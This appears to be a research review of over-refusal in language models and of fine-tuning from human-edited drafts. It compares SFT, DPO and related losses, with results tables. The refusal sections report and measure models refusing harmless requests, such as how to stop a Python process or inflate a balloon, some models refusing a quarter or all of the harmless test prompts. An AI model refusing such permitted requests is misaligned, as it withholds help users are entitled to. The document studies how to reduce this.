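Researchers agree most on removing moral comment from refusals. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) counts judgmental language as a fault in any refusal and gives "That request is reprehensible" as an example. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates replies on a refusal scale from 1 (a direct answer) to 5, and gives moralizing replies a 5.

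Sources agree less on the rest. Mu and colleagues' ideal response to a plainly harmful request contains only a brief apology and a statement of inability. Under the rubric in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a refusal should also give a short reason and may offer a safe alternative.

### Three responses to a question about Python

XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Suppose a model's draft refuses to answer this question, one person lightly edits the draft, and another person answers the question without seeing the draft. All three responses are invented.

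| Part | Draft | Light edit | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse | Help |
| Opening | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | "I understand this may be urgent, but I'm not able to help," | "Press Ctrl+C in the window where it's running." |
| Reason | "I don't give instructions that could cause harm." | "because it could cause harm." | None needed |
| Moral comment | "Killing is wrong." | Removed | None |
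| Help | None | "Your computer's documentation may have what you need." | "If that fails, look up its process ID and run `kill` followed by that number." |

The edit improves the reply's tone, but the user's program is still running. On the five-point scale, the edit would probably move the reply from 5 to 3, an ordinary refusal with little useful help.

Suppose the model refuses this question in 60% of its drafts, and editors soften every refusal but reverse none. Then 60% of the demonstrations are still refusals, and a model that fits them fully will refuse as often as before, but more politely. It also learns to give the false reason that stopping a program could cause harm. If the team used greedy drafts, refusals could become more common, as "Certainly!" did.

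Fine-tuning on the written answer trains the model to help. This should be easy to learn, because the model already answers the question 40% of the time and can evidently explain how to stop a process. For the same reason, the editor may not need to write the answer from scratch. If the team samples five drafts, there is a 92% chance that at least one answers the question, and the editor can start from that one. Writing from scratch matters more for questions the model almost always refuses.

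### Why light editing may leave the decision alone

Light editing may usually change a refusal's tone without changing the decision to refuse. No study seems to have tested this, but there are several reasons to expect it.

First, an editor can make a refusal kinder with a few words, but reversing it means discarding nearly the whole draft and writing an answer. The editor may also lack the knowledge to write that answer. Someone who has never programmed may not know what a process is, and will find the refusal reasonable.

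*Beemo* and *HelpSteer3* both excluded drafts that needed too much change. Such rules would remove most wrongful refusals from the dataset, because editors would have to turn them into answers, while keeping refusals that only need polishing.

Editors are probably also reluctant to turn refusals into answers because of who is held responsible. An editor who does this is to blame if the answer proves dangerous, while few people get into trouble for leaving in a polite refusal.

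One live trial provides evidence against this hypothesis. Physicians kept the pleasantries in AI-drafted replies and changed the substance. They knew the subject and were responsible for the patient, so they had both the ability and a reason to correct what mattered. The hypothesis is most plausible for contractors who have neither, especially if their instructions are mainly about tone.

A team could test this with little effort by comparing how often people refuse harmless questions when they start from a refusing draft and when they start without one. The first rate minus the second measures the draft's effect on the decision to refuse.

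Developers sometimes want to change what a model says when it refuses, but not which requests it refuses, which is sensible if it already refuses the right ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that does this automatically by steering the model toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

### What laboratories report about human-made refusals

Mu and colleagues are the most candid about what can go wrong. Their annotators knew OpenAI's policies and had labelled similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they sampled four replies from a model, rated them from 1 to 7, and either copied an existing reply or wrote their own as the "ideal" one. The ideal replies became SFT demonstrations, and the ratings trained a reward model. The annotators could also use special instructions that made the model produce perfect refusals, so some of these human demonstrations may have been written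 entirely by the model.

The first model trained on this data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation because the ratings were imbalanced. Annotators were told to collect varied replies, but not how often to include a bad refusal of a harmless prompt, and only a third of the harmless prompts had one. As a result, the reward model's training set had three times as many good refusals as bad ones, which was enough to cause the problem even though safety data made up just 1% of the set. OpenAI fixed this by adding refusals from a list of about 50 as bad examples for the harmless prompts.

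Even the corrected data made the model overcautious. These are the results for a mid-sized model, before and after reinforcement learning. (The original table appears to have the headings of the last two columns swapped; the order here follows the paper's text.)

| Training | Refusals in the ideal style | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 0% | 71.1% | 97.3% |
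| SFT, human safety data | 53.9% | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| SFT, model-written safety data | 56.2% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| SFT, outdated safety data | 6.7% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Human data, after reinforcement learning | 93.8% | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Rule-based rewards, after reinforcement learning | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

The model trained on human data learned how to word refusals much better than when to refuse. After reinforcement learning, 94% of its refusals had the ideal style, but it refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. The demonstrations don't seem to be the main cause, since SFT on human replies and SFT on model-written replies gave nearly the same results. Most of the difference from OpenAI's alternative method came from reinforcement learning, where that method rewarded the model for following explicit rules, such as including a short apology and avoiding judgment.

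The help offered in a refusal can also reflect annotators' assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which is useless to people elsewhere.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes the closest case to using human-edited refusals as fine-tuning demonstrations. Meta found that human-made safety data from its suppliers was prone to errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the policy was subtle. It wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals, then revised its older safety data to match through automatic rewriting and human-in-the-loop editing, with a classifier to check the tone. Meta says this significantly improved the model's wording, but reports no figures for the effect of the editing alone.

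Meta used different data to correct the model's decisions about when to refuse. It collected borderline prompts, which resemble harmful ones but deserve an answer, such as how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Annotators then wrote responses according to the guidelines. Small models needed a larger share of safety data than large ones and were worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Meta's use of different data for this purpose suggests that it didn't expect editing for tone to fix over-refusal.

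OpenAI has since moved away from treating the decision to refuse as all or nothing. Its announcement of the change, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display and might be planning a celebration or building a bomb. The technical paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), describes a reward that penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits both direct and indirect help. The model can then explain the general principles and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI found that this made models more helpful and, on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, safer.

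Editors can miss a model's polite partial answers more easily than its flat refusals. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process and the draft recommends restarting the computer, the answer looks finished even though it leaves out the command the user wanted.

Guidance on wording also goes out of date. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and reorganized the document around five values. Edited refusals can still follow retired rules long after such a change. In Mu and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on outdated safety data produced the current ideal style in only 6.7% of refusals.

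### Why the opening words matter

Since each token depends on those before it, nearly every likely continuation of "I'm sorry, but I can't" is a refusal. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers.

Let $s$ be the share of answers to harmless questions that open with an apology. If $h_1$ is the chance that an answer helps after an apology, and $h_0$ the chance after any other opening, then

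$$P(\text{help}) = s\,h_1 + (1-s)\,h_0$$

Suppose the model opens with an apology in 60% of its answers ($s$), and helps in 5% of those ($h_1$) and 95% of the rest ($h_0$). Overall, it helps 41% of the time. Doubling $h_1$ raises this only to 44%, while halving $s$ raises it to 68%. So changing how the answer opens is usually more effective than improving what comes after the apology.

That works only if the new opening is followed by an answer. If editors replace "I'm sorry" with "I understand" in half the apologetic drafts but leave the refusals in place, $s$ falls to 30%, but $h_0$ falls too, and the model still helps 41% of the time.

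The best experiment on refusal openings is by Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. A larger model rewrote the refusals into several versions, keeping the wording as similar as possible. Kim and Kim then measured how often the trained models answered XSTest's 250 harmless questions and how often they complied with a set of malicious requests.

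| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless answered, Llama 8B | Harmless answered, Mistral 7B | Malicious answered, Llama 8B | Malicious answered, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 69% | 2% | 3% |
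| Reason only, naming the request | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

Llama failed to give a full answer to 61% of the harmless questions when the refusals in its training data began with a stock refusal, even though all of those refusals were correct. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one of the questions in the paper, the model trained with stock openings refused and advised caution when handling balloons, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

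Moving the stock refusal to the end raised Llama's figure from 39% to 60%, although the refusals in the training data were just as clear. Removing the stock refusal and leaving only the reason helped more but reduced safety somewhat. Mistral complied with no malicious requests when the refusal came at the end, and with 6% when only the reason was given. The two conditions were about equally safe on four tests with more devious prompts.

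Kim and Kim's follow-up tests on Llama suggest that repeated wording causes much of the model's refusal of harmless questions. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. It answered 39% with a single refusal statement and 55% with 15 different ones.

"Thank you for asking!" appeared only in replies to harmful requests, so it still signaled what kind of reply would follow. Using the same openings for ordinary answers might remove that signal, but Kim and Kim didn't try this.

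They also tested whether the model learns to associate the stock refusal with particular words. They added the refusal only to training replies whose prompts contained one chosen word, such as "shoot" or "kill", then asked the model 50 harmless questions containing that word. It answered 72% of the "shoot" questions, down from 88% when trained without any stock refusals. For "kill", the figure fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions. The largest fall was for "money", from 60% to 36%, but the figure also fell to 42% when the refusal was attached to any of the other words, so most of that fall was not specific to "money".

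Kim and Kim found clearer evidence by inspecting which words most affected how the model began its answer to 79 harmless questions. When the training data included stock refusals, the most influential word sounded dangerous in 48 cases and was informative in only seven. For the model trained on reasons alone, that word was informative in 78 cases.

These were small base models with little other fine-tuning, and a heavily trained chat model may react less strongly to a few hundred refusals. The experiment also changed only the wording of the refusals. It shows that wording which looks like a matter of tone can change what the model refuses, but it can't show how people edit refusals.

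### How much models over-refuse

Rates of over-refusal depend heavily on the prompts. Mu and colleagues' largest model trained on human safety data refused 4.5% of XSTest's harmless questions. In a separate human evaluation that included the same questions along with prompts from real conversations, it refused about 15%, so it must have refused a much larger share of the real prompts. The rule-based model refused about 3% in that evaluation.

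Newer tests are designed to cover more of these cases. *FalseReject* (2025) has a test set of about 1,100 questions that annotators judged to look sensitive but be safe to answer in context. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds 580 prompts, some safe and some unsafe, and counts full and partial refusals separately. Separate counts are useful for edited data because a light edit may turn a full refusal into a partial one and look like a bigger improvement than it is.

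The judge can also be wrong. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people checked 500 replies that an automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. If that error rate applied elsewhere, a reported refusal rate of 20% would really be under 15%. Kim and Kim's judge counted partial and overly cautious answers as failures, so their 61% is not comparable with Mu and colleagues' 4.5%, even though both used questions from XSTest.

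Some refusals come from separate safety filters rather than the model itself. When Meta added its Llama Guard filters to both the input and the output of Llama 3, wrongful refusals in English roughly doubled. Better demonstrations can't fix refusals caused by filters, so a team should measure the model with the filters off before blaming its editors.

### Collecting refusal data

The most useful precaution is to have people read each prompt and label it "answer", "answer in part" or "refuse" before they see the draft. Labeling first helps keep the draft from anchoring their decision. If the label is "answer" and the draft refuses, the prompt goes to someone who can write an answer or find a draft that helps. *FalseReject*'s annotators judged its test questions in much the same way.

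Showing annotators a suggested label would undo some of that protection. For *Cannot or Should Not?*, GPT-4o labelled each refusal and a person then corrected the label. This is fast but brings back the problem of editing a draft. Difficult prompts should get a second, independent label. Even with detailed policies, human and automatic labels in Mu and colleagues' project differed on about 15% of the prompts that the automatic system had marked as harmless.

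Editors should also see near-identical prompts side by side, such as how to blow up a balloon and how to blow up a house. An editor who sees only the balloon draft may accept a refusal that would look absurd next to the house draft. Pairs also help in training. If a dataset has 100 prompts containing "kill" and 95 of them get refusals, the word alone predicts refusal well. Adding 90 harmless "kill" questions with real answers makes it nearly useless as a predictor.

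*Safety for Whom?* (2026) is a good source of ideas for such questions because it lists 18 types of harmless prompt that sound dangerous, including words with two meanings and dangerous verbs applied to harmless targets. Its automatic method keeps a prompt only if the model already gives a verified answer, so it drops the prompts on which the model most needs correcting, and writers can usefully spend their time on those.

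Refusals should open in varied ways, and some of those openings should also appear in ordinary answers. A guide can ask editors to begin some refusals with the reason and put the plain "no" later. It shouldn't ask for this in every refusal, because users also need to know whether they have been refused, and the rubric in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* favours explicit, prompt refusals. A team that uses such a rubric to select its data may bring back the stock opening it was trying to avoid.

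Editing the reason given for a refusal is more useful than editing the apology. In Kim and Kim's experiment, naming the requested action raised the share of harmless questions that Llama answered from 66% to 80%. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is therefore better than "this kind of behaviour is illegal", provided the refusal doesn't repeat dangerous details. This change suits light editing because it leaves the decision to refuse intact.

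Finally, the team should store the decision label separately from the text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the red lines were unchanged but much of the style guidance was gone. After a change like that, a team with stored labels can reword its refusals and recheck only the decisions that the new policy affects.

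## Training on the edit alone or on draft and edit together

A team that stores its refusal labels separately should also store its original drafts, because both contain information missing from the edited text. When an editor changes "ten minutes" to "six minutes", the edited text gives the right time, but only the original draft shows which wrong time a model tends to give. SFT on the edited text alone doesn't use that information. Other training methods use both texts, and the best choice depends mostly on how thoroughly the editors corrected the drafts and which model wrote them.

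### Four training objectives

With $q$ for the prompt, $d$ for the draft and $e$ for the edited draft, SFT minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\ln p_\theta(e \mid q)$$

The draft doesn't appear in this formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both texts. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version, $p_0$, and scores each answer $a$ by how much more probable training has made it:

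$$r(a) = \beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_0(a \mid q)} \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(r(e) - r(d)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the edit gains probability relative to the draft. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner. A team can also add the two losses together, with a weight $\lambda$:

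$$L_{\text{both}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The remaining option treats the size of the edit as a cost. A separate model $\hat c$ learns to predict how much editors would change an answer. Reinforcement learning then lowers the predicted cost while keeping the trained model close to $p_0$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\hat c(q,a) + \beta \ln\frac{p_\theta(a \mid q)}{p_0(a \mid q)}\right]$$

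Like the edit rate, this cost doesn't measure how important an edit is. A mistake that editors overlook adds nothing to it, so this method would favour mistakes editors tend to miss.

### How DPO and SFT diverge

Before training, both scores are zero, and the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\bigl(\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(e \mid q) - \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(d \mid q)\bigr)$$

If the model being trained wrote the drafts at temperature 1, this difference has the same average as the gradient of SFT on the edits alone, because the gradient on the drafts averages to zero. So DPO and SFT start in the same average direction. DPO's updates should be less noisy because most of the kept words cancel within each pair instead of over many examples.

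After that, the two methods can lead to very different models. In the earlier "Certainly!" example, SFT lowers the phrase's rate from 70% to 56%, its rate in the edited drafts, and stops there. In DPO, the drafts where editors kept "Certainly!" have no effect on its rate, because the phrase opens both texts and drops out of $r(e) - r(d)$. Only the deletions affect the rate, and they all lower it, so DPO can drive it toward zero. That is good if the editors disliked the phrase but usually didn't bother to delete it. If they deleted it only where it sounded wrong, DPO may also remove it from answers where they were happy with it.

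Unedited drafts give DPO no training signal, since the two texts in the pair are identical. The combined DPO and SFT loss still uses them through its SFT term.

### Why SFT on partial edits leaves an error

SFT teaches a model to write like the edited drafts, so any faults the editors leave in place end up in the model too. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, put a bound on this error. Let $p^*$ be the ideal model, which balances low editing cost against staying close to the starting model. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest chance that an editor returns the ideal answer, whatever the draft, and let $p_e$ be the distribution of edited drafts. If $p_0$ wrote the drafts, then for each prompt

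$$D(p_e, p^*) \le (1-\gamma)\, D(p_0, p^*)$$

The distance $D$ runs from 0, when two models give every answer the same probability, to 1, when their answers never overlap. With enough examples, SFT reproduces $p_e$, so its excess cost is at most about

$$\varepsilon + O\bigl((1-\gamma)\, D(p_0, p^*)\bigr)$$

More data reduces $\varepsilon$ but not the other term, which grows with the gap between the drafts and the ideal answers and shrinks as editors correct the drafts more fully.

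Suppose 20% of drafts are ideal, and editors never spoil one of those. If editors make 90% of the other drafts ideal, 8% of the training answers still fall short. If they fix only 30%, 56% fall short, and collecting ten times as many examples won't change that share. Starting with 60% ideal drafts would lower it to 28%. Repeating the process with new drafts from each trained model also helps, but editors who fix 30% of flawed drafts would need seven rounds to do better than editors who fix 90% do in one.

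Misra and colleagues' guarantee for DPO has no leftover term of this kind. With enough pairs, DPO can come as close to the ideal model as the team likes, provided the editors satisfy a balance condition:

$$\frac{P(\text{editor turns } d \text{ into } e)}{P(\text{editor turns } e \text{ into } d)} = \frac{p^*(e \mid q)}{p^*(d \mid q)}$$

If the ideal model gives the six-minute answer nine times as often as the ten-minute one, editors must change ten to six nine times as often as they change six to ten, though they can leave either answer alone most of the time. The condition can therefore still hold if editors change too little, but not if they share a bad habit, such as always replacing a good word with a worse one. The number of pairs needed can also be very large if the data doesn't cover the kinds of answer the model might learn to give.

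Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They assume only that an edit captures some share $\alpha$ of the possible improvement. When the model trains on draft–edit pairs and writes each new draft, the bound on its average shortfall is proportional to $1/\alpha$. Reducing the share from a half to a quarter doubles the bound, but the model can still learn. Edits that make the answer worse add a noise term, which is also multiplied by $1/\alpha$.

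### Thorough and partial editors in an experiment

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on summaries and emails. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B edited them. For each type of document, Qwen had a list of preferences that Llama was not given, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. A thorough editor applied the whole list, while a partial editor applied a random subset each time. Each training set had either 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails.

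For the test, each trained model wrote 200 new texts, and a thorough editor corrected them. The table shows the average number of word edits divided by the length of the model's text. Lower is better, and the figure can exceed 1 when the editor adds a lot.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
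| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The SFT results largely matched the theory. On summaries, SFT reduced the editing needed by over 40% when the editors had been thorough, but by almost nothing when they had made only partial edits.

The evidence that DPO works better with partial edits is mixed. For summaries, its advantage over SFT (0.83 against 0.93) is smaller than the standard deviation across SFT's three runs (0.19), and it disappeared when a different model acted as the editor in the test (0.78 for DPO, 0.77 for SFT). For emails, DPO had an advantage with both editor models.

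With thorough editors, DPO made the summaries worse than no training. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to cut the text off after 200 repeated characters. The SFT part of the combined loss probably limits this damage by keeping the model likely to produce the edited answers.

The combined loss did best by far on summaries but failed on emails with partial editors. Misra and colleagues suspect they chose $\lambda$ poorly. They picked it by testing on held-out edits, and those results may not predict performance in use.

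They therefore also tried keeping all the trained models and choosing among them during the test. For each new text, an algorithm picked the model with the lowest average editing cost so far, after subtracting a bonus for models it had rarely tried. This method was never the best, but its largest gap from the best result was 0.16, the same as for the combined loss, compared with 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO. A data team could do something similar by drafting its next batch with several trained models and seeing which drafts need the least correction.

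Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost-based method because it was too hard to implement. Their editor models also lacked the anchoring and fatigue of human editors, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the differences would be with people.

### SFT first, then pairs

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, which used real post-edits, SFT did well on translation quality, even though it also made the uncorrected drafts more probable.

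The study trained Tower, an open multilingual model, on 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian examples. Its pair loss, a variant of DPO called IPO, aims for a fixed gap between edit and draft instead of an ever wider one:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \left(\ln\frac{p_\theta(e \mid q)}{p_0(e \mid q)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(d \mid q)}{p_0(d \mid q)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality on which higher is better.

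| Text or training | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human post-edits | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Tower before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT on the post-edits | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| Pair loss only | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Combined loss | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then combined loss | 97.57 | 94.76 |

SFT brought the model's output up to the quality of the post-edits, which is about the most that imitation should achieve. Training with the combined loss after SFT improved quality significantly further in both languages. The gains are modest and could be inflated, because *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* used a smaller version of the same scorer to decide when to stop training. However, this method also scored better than SFT alone on MetricX, a separate measure.

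The Russian results show that a model that can't yet do the task needs SFT before it is trained on pairs. Before training, Tower often translated the instructions into Russian and ignored the text. The pair loss improved the score only from 65 to 73, because it makes the edit more probable relative to the draft, but both can remain improbable. Editors had also left 56.7% of the Russian drafts unchanged, compared with 6.4% of the German ones, so there were fewer edits to train on.

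The drafts came from other translation systems, so some of the training taught Tower to avoid mistakes it might never have made.

### Mistakes that survive SFT

In a follow-up study, *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) looked in detail at one kind of mistake, choosing the wrong term from a dictionary. For example, the English word "transfer" has 27 possible German translations in the terminology dictionary of the software company SAP, and the right one depends on what is being transferred. They collected 123,518 examples in which a machine had picked one dictionary term and the post-editor had replaced it with another.

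After SFT on these post-edits, the model chose the right term 53.7% of the time, up from 36.1%. In 34.4% of cases it made the same mistake as the original draft, even though it had not seen the drafts during SFT. Adding a pair loss, plus extra losses on the terms alone, raised accuracy to 56.3%. Extra SFT on the terms alone, without a pair loss, raised it to 56.1% but slightly reduced general translation quality. Most of the small gain over SFT alone may therefore have come from focusing training on the terms rather than from showing the model its errors.

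*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) also worked at the level of single words. It used corrections that doctors and scribes made to machine-written medical notes as part of their normal work. An algorithm aligned each draft with its edit. Training then raised the probability of words the editor had kept or added and lowered that of words the editor had removed. For a removed word with probability $p$, the loss was $-\ln(1-p)$, which is large when $p$ is close to 1.

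This way of training on draft and edit together slightly outperformed SFT on the edits alone, raising a score for matching medical terms from 61.0 to 62.1. On GPT-2, a very small model, it also beat DPO, which Yao and colleagues attribute to DPO penalizing the whole draft when most of its words were fine. That explanation is only partly right. Words before the first change cancel out in DPO, but later words shared by both versions don't cancel exactly because they follow different text.

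Edits changed only about 6% of the words in these notes, whereas 46% differed when the researchers aligned machine notes with independently written ones. So it makes sense to concentrate training on the changed words. But the method penalizes every removed word, including good words that an editor replaced out of personal preference.

### Small revisions compared with independent answers

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, examined what makes a pair of answers useful for training. Two independent answers may differ in length, tone, structure and correctness, and nothing in the pair indicates which difference made one of them better. If one answer is instead a minimal revision of the other, most of the irrelevant differences disappear. In its three-way ranking for Llama 3, by contrast, Meta seems to have wanted edits that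 improved quality as much as possible.

They also identified a weakness in DPO. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If training raises the edit's score to 1 and leaves the draft's at 0, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the edit's score to −3 and the draft's to −4, the loss is still 0.31, even though the edited answer has become much less probable. They proposed two losses that control the direction:

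$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r(e)) + \sigma(r(d)) \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r(e)) - \sigma(r(e) - r(d))$$

APO-zero makes the edit more probable and the draft less probable, which suits edits that are better than what the model now writes. APO-down makes both less probable but lowers the draft's probability more, which suits a model that already writes better answers than the edits.

In the experiment, Llama 3 8B answered 32,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo either lightly revised each answer or wrote its own from scratch. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions. Each figure comes from the best of 18 saved versions of the model.

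| Better answer in each pair | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light revision of the draft | +0.7 | +0.6 | +7.7 | −1.1 |
| Independent answer | +2.5 | −5.0 | −1.7 | −6.5 |

Light revisions worked best when paired with the drafts, while independent answers worked best with SFT alone. This suggests that a team with both kinds of data should train on them differently. Pairing an independent answer with an unrelated draft could teach the model to copy any difference between the writer and itself.

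The size of the effect is uncertain. Picking the best of 18 versions on the test questions inflates the figures, and APO-zero's average gain on the revisions was 2.9 points. On a second set of questions, APO-zero's best version gained 6.0 points and DPO's gained 5.1, a much smaller difference. A third test, AlpacaEval, favoured SFT on the independent answers. All the revisions came from GPT-4 Turbo, and human editors might be less consistent.

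### Marking faults without rewriting them

Editors can supply pairs of drafts and edits without rewriting anything themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted the passages they disliked in long answers and said why. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then rewrote those passages one at a time. Comparing two answers and marking their faults took people 455 seconds, only 9% longer than comparing them without marking anything.

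SFT on 277 finished rewrites didn't improve the model's Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) in human comparisons, which was 1383 before training and 1377 after. Training on pairs of the original and the finished rewrite raised the rating to 1612. Adding each intermediate step as another pair gave 1634, which isn't a clear improvement. Training on ordinary pairs of two independent answers gave 1465. These ratings are rough because they come from 263 human comparisons spread over seven models, but an automatic judge also ranked SFT below training on rewrite pairs.

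Plain DPO sometimes failed completely on pairs that differed by only one small change. APO-down worked best on validation data for all the rewritten pairs, even though the rewrites were meant to be improvements. One possible reason is that SFT had already made the model's outputs at least as good as the rewrites. Testing both APO losses is safer than relying on a rule about which should work.

### Edits of an older model's drafts

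Translation companies replace their systems more often than they can pay for new post-edits, so a new model may have to train on corrections of the old one's output. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied these stale edits at Amazon, with GPT-OSS 120B as the new model.

Across 24,220 English–Hindi segments, the post-edit was closer to the old system's draft in 55%, closer to the new model's own translation in 24%, and equally close to both in the rest. Editors had fixed faults, especially in style, but kept much of the old system's wording. An edit could therefore be better than the new model's translation in one or two respects and worse in most others, and SFT trains the model to reproduce both the improvements and the flaws.

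Their method has three parts:

$$L = \underbrace{\sigma(\tilde r(e)) - \sigma(\tilde r(e) - \tilde r(d))}_{\text{downward push}} + \lambda \underbrace{\max\!\left(0, \ln\frac{p_0(b \mid q)}{p_\theta(b \mid q)}\right)}_{\text{anchor}}$$

$$\tilde r(a) = r(a) + \beta\mu \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_0^t \,\|\, p_\theta^t\bigr)$$

APO-down provides the downward push by making both the old draft and its edit less probable, the draft more so. The anchor is a penalty for lowering the log-probability of $b$, the new model's own translation of the same sentence. If training lowers that log-probability by 3, the penalty is 3, but if training raises it, there is no penalty.

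The sum in $\tilde r$ is the token-level part, with weight $\mu$. Its term for position $t$ measures how far the trained model's predictions for the next token have moved from the starting model's. The probability of a whole answer can hide these changes, because a rise at one token may offset a fall at another. The terms in the sum can't be negative, so they never offset each other.

The next table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of segments passing each check. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked 5,000 English–Hindi segments.

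| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Downward push only | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward push and anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| All three parts | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |

SFT improved fluency but made terminology worse and hardly improved style, although the researchers had selected the Hindi edits for their style and punctuation changes. SFT outputs were also the closest in wording to the post-edits, so tests that use the post-edits as references can overstate their quality. The downward push and the anchor each had little effect alone but a considerable effect when combined.

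A model can learn from edits while becoming less likely to produce them, probably because it learns the direction of the change from draft to edit and goes further than the edit does. For example, the post-edits kept a formal Hindi word for "enter", while the trained model used the everyday borrowing that the company's style guide required.

Going further also led the model to simplify some translations too much. When professional translators checked 2,000 segments, the share passing every check rose by 13.8 points, but the share passing on accuracy fell by 3.5 points. Most of the new accuracy failures were minor, such as a phrase left in English. A company may accept such errors in a shopping app but not in instructions for a medicine. On English–Turkish, where the researchers hadn't filtered the edits, the method gained 4.6 points overall with no loss of accuracy, though no human checked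 those results.

Dhaipule and colleagues advise against using their method in two cases. If the edits are better than the new model's answers throughout, the model should be trained to imitate them, because lowering their probability wastes good examples. If the new model is already better in every respect, it has nothing left to learn from the old edits.

### Turning edits into instructions

Fine-tuning may be unnecessary when an edit expresses a preference that can be stated in a sentence. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had GPT-4 read each substantial edit and describe the preference behind it, such as a liking for bullet points. The system stored that description with the text it applied to. For a new text, it looked up the most similar earlier texts, merged their descriptions and added the result to the prompt.

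Over 200 rounds, the system reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. GPT-4 also simulated the editor, with preferences that varied by type of document. Inferring one preference for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, so looking up similar cases matters. In a small test, three people edited 20 outputs according to the stated preferences. They left 60% of the system's outputs unchanged, compared with 77% when the system had the true preference.

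A data team can also use the descriptions to spot individual editors' preferences. If half the edits come from one editor's dislike of semicolons, the team can leave those edits out of training or add a rule about semicolons to the style guide. Gao and colleagues also point out that people can read and correct an inferred preference, which they can't do with a fine-tuned model's parameters. The method suits style and format better than facts, since a description such as "prefers correct cooking times" doesn't include the correct times.

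### Choosing a method

A team can check how thorough its editors were by giving a sample of their edited drafts to a new editor and counting the faults that remain. Raters can check whether the edits are stale by comparing them blind with the current model's answers to the same prompts. An older draft is not a problem in itself if raters still prefer the edited version on all the prompts.

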